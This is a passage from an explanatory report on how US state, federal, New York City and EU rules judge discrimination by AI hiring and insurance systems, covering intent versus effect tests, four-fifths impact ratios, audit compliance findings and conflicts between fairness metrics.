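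An evaluator can still learn something from a model's outputs by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. If the woman's score is consistently lower, the model is responding to sex, whether or not anybody wanted it to. A developer that sees this result and sells the model anyway is in a harder position than Massachusetts was with its veterans' preference. Massachusetts knew that the preference would favour men, but it was neutral on its face. Because a screener that deducts points for a woman's name isn't neutral, a court might well treat its knowing use as intentional discrimination.

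Some models also write out reasoning before they answer. A logged line such as "she may soon take maternity leave" closely resembles a hiring manager's remark, for which an employer would ordinarily be responsible. The Texas legislature did not address whether a company is responsible for a model's reasoning in the same way.

### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Public Act 103-0804*, or HB 3773, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or other terms of employment. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, or use AI for these purposes without notifying employees. In an article collected in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, the law firm Mayer Brown reads the discrimination clause as concerned with outcomes,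 not intent.

The clause covers recruitment and hiring but protects "employees", which the statute defines to include applicants for apprenticeships without mentioning other job applicants. An employer could argue that its rejected applicants have no protection, but a court would probably resist a reading that gave the word "hiring" so little effect. The clause also omits the defence that a practice serves a real need of the job, which Duke Power could not prove. Illinois courts may treat that defence as part of the meaning of "discrimination".

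The zip code ban looks like a rule in Kaplow's sense, since anyone can check whether a model uses zip codes. But it is unclear whether an employer who uses them to estimate commutes is using them "as a proxy" if the results happen to correlate with race. A model can also infer much of the same information from other details. Mondaq lists first names, college attended, credit history and hobbies as possible proxies.

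The legislature ordered the Illinois Department of Human Rights to write any rules necessary to implement the clause. The department proposed some in May 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). They would have set when and how employers must notify people about AI, but the department's description of them mentions no measure of discriminatory effect. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that by June 8 the department had temporarily withdrawn the proposed rules and cancelled the public hearing, and that employers must still obey the statute.

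The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) bars employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual defences. A neutral system with an adverse impact is lawful only if the employer shows that it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The council took its definition of adverse impact from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

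The most unusual clause makes "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. The quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and what the employer did about them. The law firm Duane Morris points out that employers have no duty to test. However, an employer with no tests gives its opponent an argument, and the title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes this practical effect.

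Employers must also preserve automated-decision data for four years, including data used to customise a system for them. They must record each applicant's race, sex and national origin separately from the application, unless another law forbids it. An effect test depends on these records, because nobody can compare selection rates without knowing who was in each group.

The council left developers' liability largely to the state legislature, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025). But under its rules, an agent that performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, also counts as an employer. A vendor that receives applications and returns a shortlist is more exposed to liability than one that only licenses software. According to the National Law Review, the ban on aiding and abetting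 discrimination might also cover companies that design or implement the tools.

### The federal retreat from effect tests

President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability, which judges discrimination by effect, "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to make enforcing such liability a low priority, review pending cases within 45 days, and review existing consent judgments and injunctions within 90. It also directed the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose such liability. A year later the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

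The president could not repeal Title VII by executive order, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, as the law firm Ogletree explains. The order changed the work of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the commission had relied on disparate impact to challenge hiring practices and had made AI in recruitment a priority. The order makes it difficult for the commission to pursue technology that discriminates unintentionally. Scott (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, accused the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, of ignoring the law, and cited *Griggs* and later Supreme Court decisions that upheld disparate-impact analysis.

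In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines violate the Constitution because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers to make decisions by race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). It reads Title VII as forbidding "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. The opinion does not bind courts, but it moves the federal government's position close to the Texas statute.

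Agencies have begun to remove the supporting rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on inadvertent hiring discrimination. Ogletree warns that withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove employers' safe harbour for properly validated tests while leaving them open to suits under the statute. California's rules cite the 1978 text of the guidelines, so a federal withdrawal probably would not change them.

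In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex. Seyfarth notes that it needs a final rule to do so. California has let employers submit the federal reports in place of its own, so if those reports end, employers would have to go back to the state form. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, cut back its own use of disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*).

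### One résumé screener in three states

Suppose a retailer uses the same résumé screener in Houston, Chicago and Los Angeles. In each city, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the software forwards 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%) to a manager. If the software's choices had nothing to do with sex, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 times. Nobody at either company wanted this gap, but the vendor trained the model on the retailer's past hires, who were mostly men, and the model learned to mark down career breaks.

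In Texas, neither the retailer nor the vendor has violated HB 149, because the gap is the only evidence against them. A rejected woman in Houston can still sue the retailer under Title VII, where she can use the gap to begin a case.

In Chicago, the retailer has probably violated HB 3773 unless a court lets it justify the penalty for career breaks. Failing to give notice would be a separate violation, even if the selection rates were equal. The act places no duty on the vendor and will affect it mainly through customers who demand test results or a promise to pay their legal costs.

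The Los Angeles office must show that favoring applicants without career breaks is job-related and necessary. That might be possible for a job that requires recent surgical practice, but it would be difficult for shop work. If the office tested the screener each year, found the disparity and told the vendor to remove the feature, it can use that record as evidence of a serious effort. If it never tested the screener, the applicants can use that against it. If it found the disparity and did nothing, its own report is the applicants' strongest evidence. The vendor may also be liable if it did the screening for the retailer.

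One email could change the result in Texas. If a Houston manager had written to the vendor, "Mark down the gaps, we don't want mothers," the same figures of 150 men and 90 women would become evidence of intentional discrimination. The vendor would also face liability if it had understood the request and built the feature for that purpose.

The outcome is less clear when there is intent but no visible gap. Suppose the manager asks the vendor to mark down graduates of women's colleges, but women do well on other features and both sexes pass at 24%. HB 149 can still apply because it forbids developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate, even though there is no sign of that intent in the selection rates.

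The Supreme Court is considering a related problem in a case from Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents allege that the county designed neutral admissions rules for four selective schools to disadvantage Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the suit because those pupils' share of places still exceeded their share of applicants. The justices agreed in October 2026 to decide whether plaintiffs must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates.

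A victory for the parents could complicate efforts to fix the screener. Adding five points to every woman's score would plainly discriminate against men. Dropping the career-break feature is much safer, but if the retailer dropped it to change the balance of the sexes, a rejected man might call the change a neutral rule with a discriminatory purpose. The case is a constitutional challenge to a public body, so a ruling would affect a private retailer only indirectly.

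### The choice between the two tests

The strongest reason to judge AI by its effects is that machine learning can discriminate without anyone intending it. The California Civil Rights Council gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it copies patterns in a male-dominated workforce. Under an intent test, nobody is liable for the tool's decisions, although the women lose the same jobs they would have lost to a prejudiced manager. An effect test gives the employer a reason to look for such patterns, which it can detect more easily than any applicant because it holds all the applications.

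An effect test can also condemn a gap that reflects a real difference between applicants, as with the lender with perfect foresight. The 2025 order makes a stronger claim, that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" against anyone with unequal results and pushes employers to "engage in racial balancing". The first part is overstated. Under Title VII as courts have applied it, plaintiffs must link a significant disparity to a specific practice, and the employer can defend the practice as a business need. The second part is more persuasive. An employer that fears a lawsuit and cannot cheaply prove that its test predicts performance may find it easier to adjust the test until the groups' results look balanced. Much therefore depends on how demanding the business defence is, and California and the Office of Legal Counsel disagree sharply about that.

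An intent test spares companies that did not mean to discriminate, and it gives them little reason to balance their results by race or sex. It may also make testing for bias legally safer, because a Texas employer that finds a gap between groups has not thereby intended it, while in California ignoring a test result hurts the employer's case. But companies control most of the evidence of intent, and a careful discriminator will put little in writing. An intent test also cannot guide training, because a developer can record why it chose each feature and dataset but cannot measure good faith from a batch of outputs.

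An effect test is much closer to a requirement that a model can be trained to meet, because a developer can compute selection rates on past applications. But Illinois did not specify a metric or a passing threshold, so an engineer who reduced the screener's gap from 12 percentage points to 4 would not know whether the result was lawful. California's reference to the Uniform Guidelines partly addresses this, because they include a rule of thumb that compares each group's selection rate with four-fifths of the highest group's. By that measure, the screener's 18% is too low, since four-fifths of the men's rate is 24%.

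## Fairness as a number: audits and selection ratios

The retailer's screener fails the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, in which four federal agencies set out how they would judge employment tests. The agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate, and the screener's ratio is 0.6.

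The agencies can depart from the threshold in either direction. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and investigators may disregard a larger one that rests on a handful of applicants. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. Vendors nevertheless had a number to aim for, and in 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to calculate and publish the same ratio but sets no minimum for it.

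### What New York City makes employers calculate

Local Law 144 binds employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion in New York City. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* defines such a tool as one that produces a score, classification or recommendation that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website.

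The council left the details of the test to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which published two drafts, held two hearings and began enforcing the law in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows "substantially assist or replace" to three situations in which the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. A hiring manager who sees a low score but decides mainly on an interview is probably outside all three.

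The auditor works out a rate for each group. For a tool that selects or rejects people,

selection rate = members of the group selected ÷ members of the group who applied.

For a tool that gives scores,

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median ÷ members of the group scored,

where the median is the middle score of all the applicants. In both cases,

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that did best.

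The auditor repeats this for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. In DCWP's first example, a résumé screener selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The selection rates are 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98.

The scoring rate can fail to reflect who gets interviewed, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test and 50 of each score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The employer can publish the ratio of 1.00 without disclosing the interview rates.

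Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool in actual use. They may pool records from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use test data if they explain where it came from. The auditor cannot have helped build or distribute the tool, and cannot have a job with the employer or vendor or a material financial interest in either.

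The employer then publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and instructions for requesting another selection process, though it need not offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

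The city thus supplied four of the five parts of a testable requirement but omitted the fifth, a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 complies with Local Law 144 as fully as one that publishes 0.98. But the council preserved candidates' right to sue under other laws, and a rejected applicant could cite the 0.30 in court as evidence of disparate impact.

The council also took its list of racial and ethnic groups from the form employers use to report workforce data to the EEOC. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed ending that report. If it does, the city's law will define its categories by a form that employers no longer file. A court would probably keep the old categories, but the council could remove the doubt by writing them into the law.

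### Three measures that cannot all agree

Like the lender with perfect foresight, a screener that makes mistakes can have a low selection ratio even if its error rates are the same for both groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of groups A and B, and 60 of A's applicants and 30 of B's are qualified. A screener accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It accepts 52 people from A (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from B (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

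| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 52% | 31% |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly accepted | 10% | 10% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 92% | 77% |

The impact ratio is 31 ÷ 52, or 0.60, so the screener fails the four-fifths rule. It also violates demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Its error rates are equal, since it wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified people. But it violates predictive parity, one of the measures Northpointe relied on in defending COMPAS, because 92% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 77% of those from B.

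No amount of tuning would satisfy all three. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, known as its base rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of qualified people the screener accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of unqualified people it accepts. Then

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here the difference is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the gap between 52% and 31%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the screener accepts unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, which makes it no better than random selection.

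The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, studying the COMPAS dispute in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict as well. If PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of selected people who are qualified, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

When two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the screener never accepts an unqualified person. Suppose the employer requires that 92% of the people it selects from B be qualified, as in A, while still accepting 80% of B's qualified applicants. The formula gives an FPR of 2.9% for B, so the screener may accept only 2 of B's 70 unqualified applicants, compared with 4 of A's 40. An unqualified applicant from A is then more than three times as likely to be accepted as one from B. The number selected from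 B falls from 31 to 26, and the impact ratio drops to 0.50.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They asked for calibrated scores, so that in each group 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% turn out to be qualified. They also asked that qualified people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that unqualified people have the same average score, y. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

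p × x + (1 − p) × y = p.

This gives y = 1.5 × (1 − x) for group A, where p = 0.6, and y = 0.43 × (1 − x) for group B, where p = 0.3. Both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the system predicts perfectly who is qualified. The paper also proves that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

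Choosing a metric therefore means choosing between people's interests. A qualified applicant cares most about the 20% chance of wrongful rejection, while an employer cares how many people on the shortlist can do the job. Demographic parity would serve neither of them if the figures of 60 and 30 are right, but it is more attractive if they are wrong. For example, "qualified" might mean "got good reviews in a similar job", and the managers who wrote the reviews might have marked down people from B. A screener with equal error rates would then reproduce the managers' prejudice, and the selection rates would be the only figures in the table that did not depend on their opinions.

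Regulators also have a practical reason to use selection rates: an employer can calculate them from a list of applicants, their groups and the results. To calculate error rates, it would also need to know how many of the people it rejected could have done the job, which it seldom finds out.

Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. A model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, and the two effects can cancel out in the selection rate.

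An employer has few good ways to raise its ratio. In the example, it could pass the four-fifths rule by selecting 42 people from B, at least 12 of them unqualified. Or it could turn away 14 of the 52 people it selected from A, which would raise the ratio to 31 ÷ 38, or 0.82, without helping anyone in B. If it did either by applying a different cutoff to each group, two applicants identical except for their group could get different results, violating what Ramadan and colleagues call individual fairness. Different cutoffs would also be illegal where the groups are races or sexes, because in 1991 Congress banned employers from using them on employment tests.

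### Ratios that rest on a few people

DCWP's own examples show how unstable a ratio can be in a small group. In one, a résumé screener selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.79, just short of four-fifths. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. In the other, an employer scores 168 people for "culture fit", and two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. With one more of the four scoring above the median, the ratio would be 1.00, and with one fewer it would be 0.33.

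Chance alone can produce many failures of this kind. Suppose a screener ignores race and gives everyone a 50% chance of selection. It will select three or fewer people from a group of ten about 17% of the time, which puts that group's selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for a large group selected at 50%. A group of 100 falls below that threshold less than 2% of the time. If an audit contains ten groups of ten, at least one of them will fail about 85% of the time.

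The rule is too lenient for large groups. If a company selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the company passes. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would have selected another 900 women at the men's rate.

DCWP lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's numbers. But a group's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. The four women in the culture-fit example are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor must calculate their ratio. An auditor with 20,000 applicants may leave out a group of 399, whose ratio would be far more stable.

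Ferrara would replace the fixed threshold with a test that adapts to the size of the group. The test uses a conventional significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference, which expresses uncertainty as a range of probabilities, for small ones. It also reports the smallest gap the data could reveal, so for some groups the auditor would have to conclude that the data can't show whether a disparity exists. An agency could write such a test into its rules, though employers would find it harder to follow than dividing one selection rate by another and comparing the result with 0.8.

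### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Through these searches and a follow-up survey, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

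These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs carries too little weight to fall under DCWP's definition. Two employers can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies, depending on how much their managers rely on it. Outsiders cannot check, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

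Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, probably in part because of selective publication. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit makes financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of daily violations at $547,500, while a bad ratio on a public website could help rejected applicants or the EEOC bring a much larger case. No federal body has offered employers a safe harbour for results they publish under a local law. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it did not reply when they asked about it.

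Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine such ratios in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios, and each has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one will do so about half the time. Some of the low ratios are presumably noise from small groups. All of them came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

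Applicants whose race or sex is unknown are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some of these people, and in several they far outnumbered the rest. DCWP's first example has 250 of them. It also has 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selects 170, for a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They concede that the people with missing data are unlikely to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

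Auditors also had considerable freedom in choosing data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. Even when reports used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that posted the report. Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as DCWP's definition requires. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards, although the city has no pass mark, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had reported a failure.

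### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how well that worked between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

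DCWP also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations even if the telephone line works.

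DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

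DCWP may now be changing course. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and Levine would still have to overturn a refusal DCWP made less than a year earlier. A company that posts no audit remains hard to catch unless DCWP looks for violations itself.

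### Colorado's numerical trigger for insurers

Colorado came closer to giving fairness a numerical limit in its insurance law. Senate Bill 21-169 (2021) bans insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit records or shopping habits, or algorithms that use such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data or algorithm correlates with a protected trait, its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome exceeds what the group's insurance losses and costs would reasonably explain.

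"Disproportionately" and "reasonably" are value terms. The legislature left the job of defining them to the insurance commissioner, who was to write rules for each type of insurance after consulting the industry and consumers. In September 2023 the commissioner's staff, the Colorado Division of Insurance, published a draft testing rule for life insurers.

Life insurers generally do not ask applicants their race, so the draft required them to estimate it from names and addresses. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for the first name and the neighbourhood. Suppose, ignoring the first name, that 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives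 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for Black, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.9 ÷ (0.7 + 0.9), or 56%.

An insurer would then compare its approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with its rate for white applicants. If a difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to test which of its data sources caused it. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5%. Reaching a threshold would not in itself be a violation, much as an employer whose selection ratio falls below four-fifths can still defend its selection test.

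A test based on a gap in percentage points can give a different result from one based on a ratio. If an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.91, well above four-fifths, but the seven-point gap would trigger Colorado's test. If it approves 10% and 6%, the ratio is 0.60, but the four-point gap would not trigger the test. Life insurers probably approve most applicants, so Colorado's measure was the stricter of the two for that industry.

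Errors in the estimates of race could have weakened the test. Suppose that one person in five in each estimated group really belongs to the other. With true approval rates of 80% and 73%, the insurer would measure 78.6% and 74.4%, a gap of 4.2 points instead of 7, and would stop testing. A regulator that relies on estimates with this much error needs a lower trigger, or a correction for the error, to catch the gaps it intends to catch.

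The division had not adopted the testing rule by October 2025, two years after publishing the draft. In 2023 it had adopted a companion rule on how life insurers must govern and document their use of outside data, which it extended to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers covered by the companion rule must keep records of how they test for unfair discrimination, but they choose the metric and the acceptable gap themselves, as AI developers would have done under Colorado's 2024 law.

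## Fairness left to technical standards bodies: the EU AI Act

Colorado's insurers choose their own fairness metrics because the state has not finished its testing rule. Companies that sell AI systems in the EU may end up choosing theirs too, but under instructions in a technical standard. The EU AI Act contains a general duty to look for harmful bias, and the Commission has asked two private standards organisations to supply the detail. Their draft leaves the hardest choices to the companies. The European Parliament proposed including a fairness principle in the Act, but the final text omits it, according to Davis and Schwemer's abstract in Legal Theory Blog. They expect any practical content for fairness under the Act to come from harmonised standards or from duties framed in other terms, such as non-discrimination.

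### The duty in Article 10

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or decide who gets welfare benefits. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name.

A provider that trains a model must use datasets that meet several quality criteria, two of which concern bias. It must examine the data for possible biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". It must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A provider that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

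Like Colorado's legislature in 2024, the EU's lawmakers borrowed their definition of discrimination from other laws. EU equality law generally forbids a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless its user can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The retailer's screener, which marked down career breaks, might well fail that test. But neither equality law nor Article 10 specifies how large a gap between groups is too large.

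Article 10 also regulates data rather than decisions, and a model trained on sound data can still make unfair decisions. If a group supplies 5% of the training examples, a model can be wrong about every member of that group and still be right 95% of the time. A provider might find nothing wrong with the examples and discover the problem only by testing the model's answers.

To find a bias against an ethnic group, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers use such data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to it. Read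 literally, the ban on access would prevent an outside auditor from rerunning the test on the same records. The amendment extended the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, without requiring anyone to look for bias in those cases.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission asked them for standards in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced that request in 2025 with one that matched the final text. *Standardised bias?* notes that the Commission's January 2025 draft of the second request acknowledged how hard it is to put fundamental rights into technical standards.

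Experts on the committee write a draft standard, and the national standards bodies put it out for public comment. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to one of these bodies, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The national bodies then vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the result, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which brings the Article 40 presumption into effect.

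One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider uses to organise its compliance with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the two bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and that it took legal effect with its citation on October 14. A provider that follows it is presumed to have compliant procedures, but there is no presumption that its data or model is free of bias.

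prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias, is the one that will matter for fairness. The project began in August 2024, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* page, and the draft opened for comment in October 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists prEN 18283 as serving Article 10 and notes that prEN 18284, a companion draft on dataset quality, incorporates it by reference. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists other standards still in preparation, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

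### Who writes the standards and who checks them

The national standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. The public cannot see the membership list, and the European Commission can see which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission described these arrangements in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited an internal survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not explain in its reply whether an independent may be a consultant with AI companies as clients. A headcount is also weak evidence of who does the drafting, because drafting takes time that a large company can pay for more easily than a charity can.

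EU law formally recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. All four follow JTC 21's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every group. The EU pays the consumer organisation about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation €366,000, but those sums cover their work on every kind of standard, from toys to machinery.

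Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They explain the law and warn about drafts that the Commission would reject, but they neither vote nor draft. The Commission's main power is deciding whether to cite the finished standard. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, because that standard rests on a different understanding of risk. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. Parliament and the member states can object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

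The officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible and objectively verifiable tests, and avoid interpreting the law. These instructions are difficult to follow for bias. Deciding how large a gap is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination is a legal judgment, so a committee that set the limit at five percentage points might be accused of interpreting the law. If it leaves the number to providers, it leaves room for choices that may be arbitrary.

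### What the draft on bias asks for

The committee has taken the second course and tried to constrain the provider's choice. Beatrice Napolitano describes the draft in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026). The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The list includes traits familiar from American law, such as sex, race, disability and age, as well as others such as social origin, property and language. For each risk, the provider chooses a metric and justifies it. The draft acknowledges that no system can score well on every metric at once, the same conflict between metrics that divided the two sides over COMPAS.

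The provider then decides how large a disparity it will accept (its error tolerances) before it runs the tests. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

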